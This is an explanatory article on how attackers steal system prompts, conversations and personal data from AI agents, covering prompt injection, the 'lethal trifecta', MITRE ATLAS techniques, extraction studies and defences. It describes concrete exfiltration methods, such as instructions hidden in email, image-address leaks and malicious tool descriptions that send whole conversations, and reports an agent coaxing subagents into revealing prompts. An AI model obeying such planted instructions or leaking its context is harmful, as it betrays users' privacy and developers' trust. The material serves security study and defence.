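# What an AI agent holds that attackers want: system prompts, conversations, personal data and tool outputs

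## What is in an agent's context and how it can leave

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. People use agents to fix programs, answer customers and clear their inboxes. The model retains nothing between steps, so the text it receives at each step must contain everything it needs, such as the developer's instructions, the user's request, an email or a page of a contract. This text is the agent's context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens that go into a model when it produces output. A token is a short piece of text that the model handles as a single number.

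The context of an agent connected to many sources brings together things its user otherwise keeps apart, such as private letters, bills, work files and notes from last month's conversations. It also contains the developer's instructions. Fraudsters, business rivals and estranged spouses could each use some part of it. Security researchers use the term exfiltration for moving data out of a system to someone who has no right to it, and they have found many ways to do this with agents.

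### How the context grows

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what goes into the context of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Before the user's first request reaches the model, the software around the model builds a list that starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, definitions of the tools the model may call, and instructions for the model. The list then includes a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions, and the agent's working folder. The user's request comes last. Instructions that a developer places before the user's first message are called a system prompt.

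The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the list and sends the whole list to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn, and when the user replies, the next turn starts with the full list. Each prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI does this to save money, because the server can reuse its earlier computation. As a side effect, a bank statement the agent opened at step 3 can still be in the context at step 40, when the agent may be reading a stranger's web page.

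An agent's context cannot grow forever, because every model has a maximum length of text. Near the limit, agents compact the context by replacing it with a shorter version. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic also recommends clearing out old tool results. Developers do this to save space and improve accuracy. It removes some private data, but a good summary keeps the facts that matter to the task, and those may well be private.

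No one can list in advance what an agent's context will contain, because many agents now start with little more than file names, links and stored queries, and load the contents when a step requires them. In practice, the context can include anything the agent's tools can reach.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools that get agents to hand over their context, divides that context into task-specific and cross-task parts. Task-specific context consists of the user's current prompt, the conversation so far and the record of steps, including the model's intermediate reasoning and its earlier tool calls. Cross-task context outlives the task and consists of memory (the user's preferences and summaries of past sessions), a store of documents from which the agent retrieves passages, and the list of installed tools with their descriptions. An attacker can learn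 about someone's health or debts from a conversation, and even the tool list can reveal a person's profession or employer.

How an attacker can steal an agent's context depends on where it is held. Memory, documents and tool lists are usually in files or databases, where a malicious tool with the agent's disk access can read them. A tool normally sees only the parts of the current conversation that the agent passes to it as input, so an attacker who wants the conversation has to influence what the model writes.

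That is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stream. The surrounding software initially keeps them apart. Codex, for example, labels every item with a role, which is system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. Bolin says the role indicates how much weight the content should have. Training can make a model more likely to respect such a ranking, but does not guarantee it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" and concludes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

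In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, for example, a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing the query so that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. The NCSC concluded that a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection may never exist for language models.

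### An invented example: the landlord's email

Ruth, an invented tenant, uses an assistant that can search and send her email, search her documents and read her calendar. She asks it to answer an email from her landlord. He is raising the rent from £1,150 to £1,240 a month in March and wants to know whether she is staying.

The first context holds the system prompt, the tool definitions, some account details, two notes from memory and Ruth's one-line request. The model requests an email search for the word "rent". The search returns three messages: the landlord's, one Ruth sent to her sister in January, and one from the caretaker about rent for the bicycle store. The model then requests a document search, which returns a clause of the tenancy agreement and a page of a bank statement, because it shows the rent payments. The model drafts a reply and is ready to call the tool that sends it.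 By now the context contains the following.

| Item | Where it came from | Who could want it | Does anything mark it as sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | A rival developer, or an attacker preparing to manipulate the assistant | At most a sentence asking the model to keep it secret |
| Tool definitions (search email, send email, search documents, read calendar) | The developer and the makers of any tools Ruth added | An attacker choosing a target | No |
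| Ruth's name, her email address and the date | The assistant's software | Senders of fraudulent email | No label, though a filter can recognise an email address |
| Memory: Ruth likes short replies; she lost her job in November | Earlier conversations | The landlord, lenders, loan fraudsters | No |
| Ruth's request | Ruth | Hardly anyone | No |
| The landlord's email | The landlord, through the email tool | Someone who wants to impersonate him | No |
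| Message to her sister: Ruth could pay £1,300 if she had to, but hopes to leave by summer | Ruth's mailbox, through the email tool | The landlord | No |
| The caretaker's message, with the new code for the street door | The caretaker, through the email tool | A burglar | No; four digits look like any other number |
| Clause of the tenancy agreement | Ruth's documents | Someone who wants to impersonate either party | No |
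| Page of the bank statement | Ruth's documents | Fraudsters and the landlord | No label, though a filter can recognise the account number |
| Record of steps: searches, intermediate reasoning, draft reply | The model | Anyone who wants the items above, since it repeats parts of them | No |

Ruth's remark to her sister is the most valuable line for the landlord, because it would tempt him to ask for another £60 a month. It matches no known pattern, so a filter that looks for card numbers or passwords would let it through. It also carries no sensitivity label (a mark of confidentiality that software can check). The reply needs only the landlord's email, the tenancy clause and a word from Ruth about her plans. The agent also collected the bank statement and the door code because they matched a search for "rent".

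### Prompt injection and the three conditions for theft

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as a web page, document, email or support ticket. Willison, who named the attack after SQL injection, complains that many people now think the term means only the direct form, in which someone tricks a chatbot into an embarrassing answer.

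Direct injection would be of little use against Ruth, because she is the one typing and could look up everything in the context herself except the system prompt. It matters much more for an agent that serves the public, such as a letting agency's assistant with access to every tenant's file, because anyone could be typing. The danger for Ruth is indirect injection, because anyone who knows her address can put text in her mailbox. Her landlord could do it, and so could a stranger whose message contains the word "rent".

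Willison argues that an attacker can steal data in this way only if one agent combines three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. An email tool is an obvious way to send the data, but almost any web request will work, including one that loads an image, because the address of the request can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks can carry the text in the same way.

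Ruth's assistant meets all three conditions. It has access to private data in her memory notes, her mail and her bank statement. It reads untrusted content, which includes the landlord's email and every other message from outside. It can send data out through its mail tool. Suppose the landlord adds a passage, invisible to Ruth, that instructs the assistant to mention her finances and her plans in the reply. If the model follows it, the theft is a single email to the landlord, which Ruth asked the assistant to write, so a rule against mailing strangers would not catch it.

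Ruth could not easily give up any of these conditions. The assistant has to read outside mail to answer the landlord, and it needs her documents to check the tenancy agreement. Removing its ability to send mail would be the least disruptive change, since it could leave drafts for Ruth to review. But her safety would then depend on her reading every draft carefully, and the assistant could still leak data by loading images if it kept that ability. Limiting the private data it sees is easier than removing all of it. The software could search only the landlord's messages, which would keep the sister's message out of the context.

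Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether, and he is sceptical of products marketed as able to detect injections. A filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He also worries about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers. Each maker can secure its own product, but only the user is in a position to notice that a mail reader from one company and a web tool from another complete the combination. A single tool can also be enough. GitHub's own MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, open private code repositories and publish changes.

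### An agent's data sources in MITRE's ATLAS

Security specialists now list an agent's data and configuration among attackers' targets. Their main reference is ATLAS, a public catalogue of numbered techniques for attacking AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS also covers tactics and countermeasures, and that new releases now come out monthly. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to develop a set of techniques against agents, which it added to ATLAS in September 2025. Two of them directly concern the contents of an agent's context.

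The entry *Discover AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0084) in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) covers reconnaissance. An attacker who wants to know what an agent can reach may open its configuration files or control panel, or ask the agent which tools it has. The sub-entries describe what the attacker can find. "Embedded knowledge" means the agent's data sources, which may hold customer records, internal policies or intellectual property. "Tool definitions" reveal further sources and possible ways to get data out, such as sending email. "Activation triggers" are events that start the agent, such as an incoming message, and an attacker who knows them can start it from outside. MITRE added a fourth sub-entry in March 2026, on chains of program calls that could let an attacker run code. An attacker could work out from the tool list in Ruth's table that all three of Willison's conditions hold.

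MITRE lists the collection of this data as *Data from AI Services* (AML.T0085). One sub-entry covers document stores, which can include most of an organisation's internal documents, and another covers data that an agent fetches through its tools. MITRE says such services attract attackers because organisations are making them the central point of access to their data, and because an agent may have permission to reach sources that its users cannot open themselves. Direct injection against a company's agent is therefore useful to an attacker, who can act with the agent's permissions.

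Attackers target the files that define an agent. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* lists system prompts, tool settings and skills (packages of instructions and scripts) among the publicly accessible material that attackers collect. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* covers the keys and tokens often stored in the same files.

One of the catalogue's case studies shows the whole sequence. Zenity built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one that the consulting firm McKinsey had built. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's earlier dealings with the firm and emailed the details to a suitable consultant. Zenity's researchers first identified an inbox that an agent was managing. They used prompt injections to learn the agent's knowledge sources and tools, then used this information to write a prompt that made the agent retrieve private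 customer data from its document store and customer database and send it out through its email tool. Microsoft fixed the flaw quickly. MITRE notes that the researchers' prompts no longer work but that others may.

### Demonstrations and incidents

The researchers in the Copilot Studio case attacked their own agent, so no customer lost anything. Researchers stage demonstrations like this one to show that a theft can work, whereas an incident shows that real victims have lost data. Most published evidence about agents consists of demonstrations.

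MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for an ATLAS technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, AML.T0084, AML.T0085 and all their sub-entries are rated "Demonstrated", while AML.T0086, which covers sending data out through an agent's tools, is rated "Realized".

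The higher "Realized" rating does not by itself establish that anyone has stolen a real victim's data by prompt injection, because AML.T0086 covers both injections that misuse a legitimate tool and tools that are themselves malicious. ATLAS also refers to a real case of the second kind, in which an email tool with a back door stole its users' mail. Such a tool can send the message the user wanted and silently add the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The theft happens in the tool's code, without the model following any planted instruction.

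ATLAS also sorts its case studies into exercises and incidents, and these labels can also mislead. In July 2025 someone slipped a malicious instruction into Amazon's programming assistant, Amazon Q, and Amazon shipped it in a release. MITRE classes this as an incident, although a syntax error kept the code from running and no customer was harmed. In January 2026 a researcher published a poisoned add-on for the personal assistant ClawdBot, now OpenClaw, and sixteen strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE classes this as an exercise because the researcher only wanted to warn them. Other bodies use "incident" more broadly. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed a category for harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction, alongside one for attacks on AI systems.

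A demonstration proves that there was a way to get data out of a particular product on a particular day. Willison lists seventeen from April 2023 to June 2025, against products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took. An old demonstration is therefore poor evidence about the same product today, but the steady supply of new ones suggests that the fixes leave the underlying weakness in place.

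Known incidents show that someone thought the attack was worth the effort. Counting them is a poor way to estimate how common the thefts are, because a victim may never find out. If the landlord's trick worked, Ruth's sent folder would contain one polite email that revealed too much. Experiments can't show how common the thefts are either. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal. A rate of 30 per cent means that the attack worked in 30 of 100 staged attempts, but Ruth's risk also depends on how often anyone tries it on her.

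## System prompts, 2022 to 2026

The first researchers who tried to extract private text from a language model application targeted its instructions. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) described two attacks on applications built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model. Goal hijacking makes the model abandon its task and print a phrase the attacker chose, while prompt leaking makes it print the developer's instructions.

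In these simple applications, a developer wrote a line or two, such as an instruction to correct spelling, and left a gap for the user's text. The attacker typed a different instruction into the gap. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that the outcome depended heavily on small details, such as the punctuation separating the developer's text from the user's. Perez and Ribeiro found that more capable models were easier to attack. Because GPT-3's answers varied from one try to the next, an attacker could also retry a failed attack.

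The first famous case came three months later, in February 2023. The day after Microsoft presented a chat version of its Bing search engine, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got it to print its instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The lines Willison (2023) quotes give the chatbot the internal name Sydney and forbid it to disclose that name or to write jokes or poems for influential politicians. They also tell it to refuse requests for its rules because these are "confidential and permanent".

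Nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was genuine. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that Bing might have made it up, since language models readily invent plausible documents. Liu replied that Bing kept reciting similar text. Willison also treated consistency as evidence in July 2025, when he asked ChatGPT's study mode for its prompt in several ways and got the same answer each time. When a developer keeps the true text hidden, agreement between attempts is often the only evidence, and one of the main studies of 2026 relies on such agreement.

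Prompt theft soon became routine. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a 2023 project, HouYi, that attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable, in some cases to prompt theft. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) examines 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and share. Prompt extraction worked on 92.2 per cent of them, and on at least 88 per cent in every category. Outsiders now collect the prompts of more than thirty AI products, including the coding agents Cursor and Devin, in public GitHub repositories.

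### From a persona to an operating manual

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts system prompts into five levels. The simplest gives the model a persona in about 100 tokens. The second adds an output format or tools and is about 250 tokens long. The third has both, plus step-by-step logic, in about 500 tokens, and the fourth adds another 100 tokens of defences against attack. The fifth level is real prompts from commercial services, which are 4,000 tokens or longer. The scale is not a historical record, because GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the first four levels on request, but products have moved roughly from the simplest level to the most complex since 2022.

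One of the invented prompts sets up a stock-control agent for a warehouse. It defines one tool to look up a product's stock, one to forecast demand and one to place purchase orders. Under one rule, the agent should check the forecast when stock falls below ten units and reorder if demand looks high. Anyone who reads this prompt learns the company's reorder threshold and the exact name of the tool that places its orders. Tool definitions often travel to the model separately from the developer's written instructions, as they do in OpenAI's Codex, but researchers who study extraction count them as part of the prompt. The model receives both before the user's first message and can repeat both.

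Developers also write permissions and business limits into prompts. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) widely used list of security risks, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a loan limit of $10,000. Other prompts specify which users are administrators, and some contain passwords and keys.

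On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, revealing how a large product builds its prompt. Version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that led back to the original source code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou reported it on X, and within hours people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) puts the leak at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) notes that it was the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year.

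The leaked code builds a new system prompt for each session. Breunig, who writes about prompt design, listed 29 components that go into it. Some are always included, such as the advice to check with the user before doing anything hard to reverse. Others depend on the situation, such as word limits that apply to Anthropic's employees but not to customers. The software adds the tool makers' instructions if the user has connected outside tools through MCP, and it adds the user's name, the current branch and the latest changes if the working folder is under version control. It assembles the definitions of about 50 built-in tools in a similar way. An attacker who extracts the prompt therefore gets the version for one session, which can contain facts about the user as well as Anthropic's instructions.

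### How much an attacker can recover

Before the leak, people could already get much of Claude Code's prompt by asking for it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so, and Claude Code printed all 6,973 tokens at once. Its subagents, which are helper agents that handle parts of a job, refused the same request. The researchers then told Claude Code to persuade the subagents to comply, and it succeeded.

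This led them to build JustAsk, in which a coding agent does the extracting. In January 2026 they ran it against 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models in one place. The agent chooses among 28 strategies that the researchers wrote beforehand, half of them single messages and half of them longer conversations. To decide what to try next, it gives each strategy the score

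r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is the share of tries with that strategy that worked, n is the number of those tries and N is the number of tries with all strategies together. The second term favours strategies that the agent has neglected. Suppose it has made ten tries. A strategy that worked in three out of five scores 1.56, while one that failed in its only try scores 2.15 and so gets another chance. The agent had 20 attempts per model.

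The researchers did not know the true prompts of most of these models, so they measured how consistent the extracted prompts were. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They compared the results of repeated attempts with one strategy, then the results of different strategies, and averaged the two similarity scores. They counted an average of 0.7 or more as success. By this measure, extraction succeeded on all 41 models. It took a single request for self-description on 33 of them and a conversation of several turns on the other eight, which were mostly OpenAI's.

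A score of this kind shows that a model's answers are consistent, which they could be without a hidden prompt. Only one of the 41 recoveries (Grok's) was verbatim. Another 29 per cent had detailed rules, and 68 per cent amounted to a basic identity and general statements about being helpful, honest and harmless. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer. No company would write a prompt that introduces its model as a rival's product, and Zheng and colleagues trace the mistake to training data that contained other models' output. If training can produce a stable but false self-description, it can also produce a stable, bland one, so some of the 41 "prompts" may be products of training.

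The evidence for JustAsk looks stronger where the real prompt is available for comparison. The recovered Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one that xAI, its developer, had published. The scores were 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming agents whose prompts are public in their source code. I think JustAsk is good evidence that polite questions recover the gist of many real prompts, but I give the 41 out of 41 result little weight.

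Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four leading models of early 2026, this time using system prompts they knew. With no protection, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0 per cent, to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A long instruction that described the known attack strategies and how to respond to each lowered the average by 18.4 per cent, to 0.587.

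Similarity scores are hard to interpret, however. In an example from Li and colleagues, the target sentence tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do this scores 59 out of 100 on BLEU, a common measure of shared word sequences, while a paraphrase of the original scores less than 3. Measures that compare meaning do better but still overstate the attacker's success. One attack got only an offer to help with stock queries from the warehouse agent, yet that reply scored 30 out of 100 for similarity to the prompt.

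Li and colleagues therefore judge an extraction in three ways. Fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original, and they also count the structural keywords in the recovered text, such as tool names, technical terms and constraints. Functionality is how similarly a model behaves under the recovered and original prompts when given the same ordinary requests. Adversarial utility is the success rate of a later attack with the recovered prompt, minus its success rate without it.

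The plain "do not reveal" instruction looks more effective when measured by keywords recovered than by similarity. When Li and colleagues added one to GPT-4o's prompt, the similarity achieved by their attack, ExtraHerO, fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of keywords it recovered fell from 50 to 15 per cent. JustAsk's defence test measured only similarity, so it may understate how much detail such an instruction protects. But Li and colleagues had not designed ExtraHerO to get past defences, and a real attacker would adapt to them.

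The researchers also found that older attacks had become less effective. A direct request recovered less as the targets went from short personas to long commercial prompts. It also did worse when the software showed the attacker only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, as many agents do. The hardest targets were six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a desktop computer. The researchers put the attack text on a web page and collected whatever the agent typed in response. They tested five older attacks against each of the six agents, and in 24 of the 30 pairings the attacker recovered no keywords.

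ExtraHerO works better because it starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and fills it in section by section, using each answer to choose the next question. It recovered 77 per cent of the keywords from one phone agent, but between 4 and 35 per cent from the other five. All six agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the newest models.

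NEVAN, a test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, hides a code in a short system prompt with a detailed order never to reveal it. The code is 16 random characters, so no model can guess it. The test counts a capture only if the exact code appears in a reply, so no judge has to decide whether a paraphrase is close enough. The attacker was an AI agent directed by a researcher. The software blacked out the code in every reply the agent saw, so that the agent could not carry it from one model to the next.

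The targets were the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026, after duplicates were removed. The agent captured the code from 296 of them. Another 50 never revealed it, and 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. The capture rate among models that could answer was 86 per cent. Most revealed the code early, in response to a single message. A first round of prepared techniques captured it from 234 models, and the agent captured it from 59 more while working alone for five and a half hours. The final stage of the campaign involved more than 2,700 conversations and produced one capture.

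Most of the newest models from the leading laboratories were among the 50 that did not reveal the code, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. In 2022, by contrast, Perez and Ribeiro found that better models were easier to attack. Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all revealed it.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a capture proves only that the model followed a user's instructions over its developer's on one occasion. The same model might refuse the next time, and it might better protect a secret with an obvious meaning, such as a credit card number, because other safeguards could apply. A capture also does not mean that the model would produce harmful content. Failure to capture a code does not prove that a model is secure, because other techniques might work. The catalogue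 is not a random sample of the models people use, and the test did not include tools, memory or retrieved documents.

Even within those limits, the result is bad news for developers who rely on an instruction to keep a particular line secret, but they can add defences outside the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a filter that checks each message on its own and then looks for suspicious patterns across the conversation. It links each message to the most similar earlier one and uses a small neural network to detect when the pattern of links resembles someone rephrasing the same request for the prompt. In tests on mixed traffic, it caught 91 to 100 per cent of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 per cent of harmless ones. Against two automated attacks that adapt to the replies, it reduced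 exact leaks to 1 per cent or less. But AdvGuard checks only what users type, and it does not cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts or hide them in a web page that the agent reads.

### What a stolen prompt is worth

Some developers guard their prompts because a good prompt takes a lot of work to write and a thief can copy it with little effort. The same reasoning applies to the software that assembles the prompt. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* notes that OpenAI publishes parts of the software around its programming agent while Anthropic kept its own closed, and infers that Anthropic saw that software as a competitive advantage.

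The second reason is that a prompt helps an attacker plan. It can reveal when the model will refuse, what exceptions it makes and which tools it has. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model whose rules let it answer more freely when a request has an educational purpose, so an attacker who has read the prompt knows to claim one. They regard extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack. Zenity's researchers began their attack on the Copilot Studio agent with the same kind of reconnaissance.

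OWASP says developers should never treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. They should keep passwords out of it and use ordinary program code, not a language model, to enforce rules such as a bank's transaction limit. The code can check every transaction, so a customer who reads about the limit in a leaked prompt still can't exceed it. OWASP also argues that keeping the prompt secret would achieve little, because people can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching what it refuses.

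Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has a public archive of the prompts for its Claude chat service that goes back to July 2024, and xAI posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok. The code editor Zed has a web page of its own "leaked" prompts, which Willison calls excellent in *Zed — Leaked Prompts*. Much of the published text is mundane. For instance, OpenAI's public instructions for Codex tell it not to bring up goblins or raccoons unless they are relevant.

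Published system prompts help outsiders only if they are complete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison could not find that line in the prompts xAI had published.

Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of Vercel, makes the commercial case for openness. Vercel's product v0 builds web applications from a conversation. After v0's prompt leaked in 2024, Ubl said the company had at first been "paranoid" about protecting it and had then given up the effort. His reason, quoted in *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* (Willison, 2024), was that having the prompt without the company's tests, models and user interface is "like getting a broken ASML machine without a manual". ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.

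Li and colleagues' results on functionality partly support Ubl's argument. On chatbots, ExtraHerO improved on earlier attacks by 12.5 per cent in fidelity but by only 2.3 per cent in functionality, so copying the text much better barely improved the imitation of the service. On agents, functionality improved by 34.3 per cent. To make an agent take the same actions, an imitator needs the right tools and steps, which the prompt describes. Ubl's argument is therefore weaker for agents than for chatbots, although an agent that behaves similarly in a test is still far from being a competing product.

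The test of adversarial utility is the best evidence of the system prompt's value to attackers. After the prompts were extracted, the test used them in a prompt injection that tried to make GPT-4o print a set phrase, much as Perez and Ribeiro had done in 2022. The table gives the injection's success rate with the prompts each extraction method recovered.

| How the attacker got the prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Success of the later attack |
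|---|---|---|
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.33% |
| Inference from the model's answers (output2prompt) | 0.34% | 40.67% |
| Inference from style and content (PRSA) | 4.79% | 52.67% |
| Direct request | 16.53% | 54.00% |
| Request to continue from the prompt's opening words (RememberTheStart) | 19.96% | 66.67% |
| Repeated refinement of a draft (T-GPS) | 10.38% | 70.67% |
| Section-by-section recovery (ExtraHerO) | 30.89% | 76.67% |

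ExtraHerO's prompts had an adversarial utility of 63 percentage points. That figure overstates their value, because the attacker's wording changed as well. Without an extracted prompt, the researchers used a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, which developers have long trained models to resist. With one, they used a milder request and attached the extracted text. The output2prompt row suggests that the change in wording had a large effect, because the success rate tripled even though that method recovered almost none of the keywords.

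Comparing only the rows that share the same wording gives a fairer estimate. The success rate rises by 36 points from output2prompt to ExtraHerO, and better extractions generally go with more successful attacks. So knowing the prompt probably helps, at least against this model and for this trivial goal. To measure the gain properly, the researchers would have to keep the wording fixed and attach the true prompt in one condition and an unrelated prompt in another.

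Agents give a more concrete reason to expect a gain, because an attacker who knows the tool definitions can order an agent to use a particular tool by name. ExtraHerO's prompts made the later attack more successful on most of the six agents. The browser agent BrowserUse was an exception at first, but the researchers then used the leaked name of its tab-opening tool to send it to a page they controlled.

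This is consistent with OWASP's position. A bank that checks its transaction limit in program code can still enforce the limit even if every customer has read the prompt. But such checks cannot stop every misuse of a tool. Ruth's assistant has permission to email her landlord, and no simple rule can tell a proper reply from one that reveals her finances. Hiding the tool definitions of an agent like hers might slow an attacker down a little, but the extraction results show that its developer cannot count on keeping them hidden.

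Publishing the prompt would save attackers that reconnaissance, which matters little if they can extract most of the prompt anyway. But a developer can publish only the text it wrote. When Claude Code's prompt reaches the model, it can also contain the user's name, recent work and standing instructions, which Anthropic has no right to publish.

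## Conversations and memory, 2023 to 2026

Unlike system prompts, which developers write, conversations come from users, who often type things they would tell few other people. In 2023 researchers showed that they could make a chatbot send a conversation to a stranger. Assistants have since gained memory, so one successful attack can now expose months of conversation.

### What people and companies disclose

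*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, by the American security company Trail of Bits, gives examples of the sensitive information people share with chatbots. Programmers paste in access keys while they work out why a connection fails, founders refine unreleased product plans, and staff in healthcare, finance and law increasingly consult chatbots while handling legally protected records. Private users can disclose equally sensitive information. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 49 per cent of chatbot users who report a mental health condition use the chatbot for therapeutic support.

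An attacker can learn more from a long record than from any single message by combining the messages. Ruth, the invented tenant, might ask in November how redundancy pay works, in January how to lower a heating bill, and in February what flats cost in another town. Each question is unremarkable, but if her landlord read all three, he would know that she has lost her job, is short of money and may leave, even without using software to infer things she never typed.

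Paul (2026) points out in *The Memory Heist* that such a record would help someone blackmail or impersonate the user, or answer security questions on the user's other accounts. Trail of Bits adds that an attacker who knows how people talk to their assistants can write them more convincing fraudulent messages.

### The first leaks

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats in their sidebar. Even a short title, such as "Redundancy pay", can tell a stranger something about the user. Nobody had attacked the service. The cause was a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch data from a shared cache. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer could stay in the connection and go to a different user. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed some payment details of 1.2 per cent of the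 paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

The first deliberate thefts of conversations used images. An attacker plants an instruction telling the chatbot to display an image from the attacker's server, with the conversation text in the image's address. When the app loads the image, it sends the text to that server, without the user clicking on anything. Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration, after the notation that chatbots use to format their replies. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the technique against Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that June.

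The same weakness kept appearing in other products. In 2024 Rehberger got the Grok assistant in X's iPhone app to send earlier chat text to an outside server, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. The attack did not work in Grok's web version, so the flaw lay in how the iPhone app handled images. Developers can prevent this attack by loading images only from servers they trust, without changing the model. According to Rehberger, however, xAI closed all his reports as "Informational".

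### Tools that ask for the conversation

Once people began connecting agents to outside tools through MCP, an attacker could get the conversation without using an image. An agent reads the description of every connected tool to decide which one to use. Trail of Bits showed in April 2025 that a malicious description can include instructions to send the conversation to the attacker.

Its demonstration tool posed as a spelling and compliance checker. The tool's description contained an instruction for the model to call it whenever the words "thank you" appeared and pass it the entire conversation. The user could chat normally for any length of time before the phrase triggered the transfer. An attacker could collect only the valuable conversations by choosing a more selective trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account. The tool could keep collecting conversations for weeks or months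 while it remained installed.

Trail of Bits argues that a careful attacker would prefer this to taking over the user's computer, because a takeover is easier to notice and the computer may be an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. The company did not measure how often its trick worked, and the description was full of commands in capital letters that a reviewer could easily spot.

Jia and colleagues supplied the measurements and avoided the blatant commands. Earlier research had focused on getting the agent to choose a hostile tool and on writing code that sends the tool's input to the attacker. ContextLeak addresses the step in between, getting the agent to pass its context to the tool. It gives the tool a name and description that make this seem necessary for the tool to work properly.

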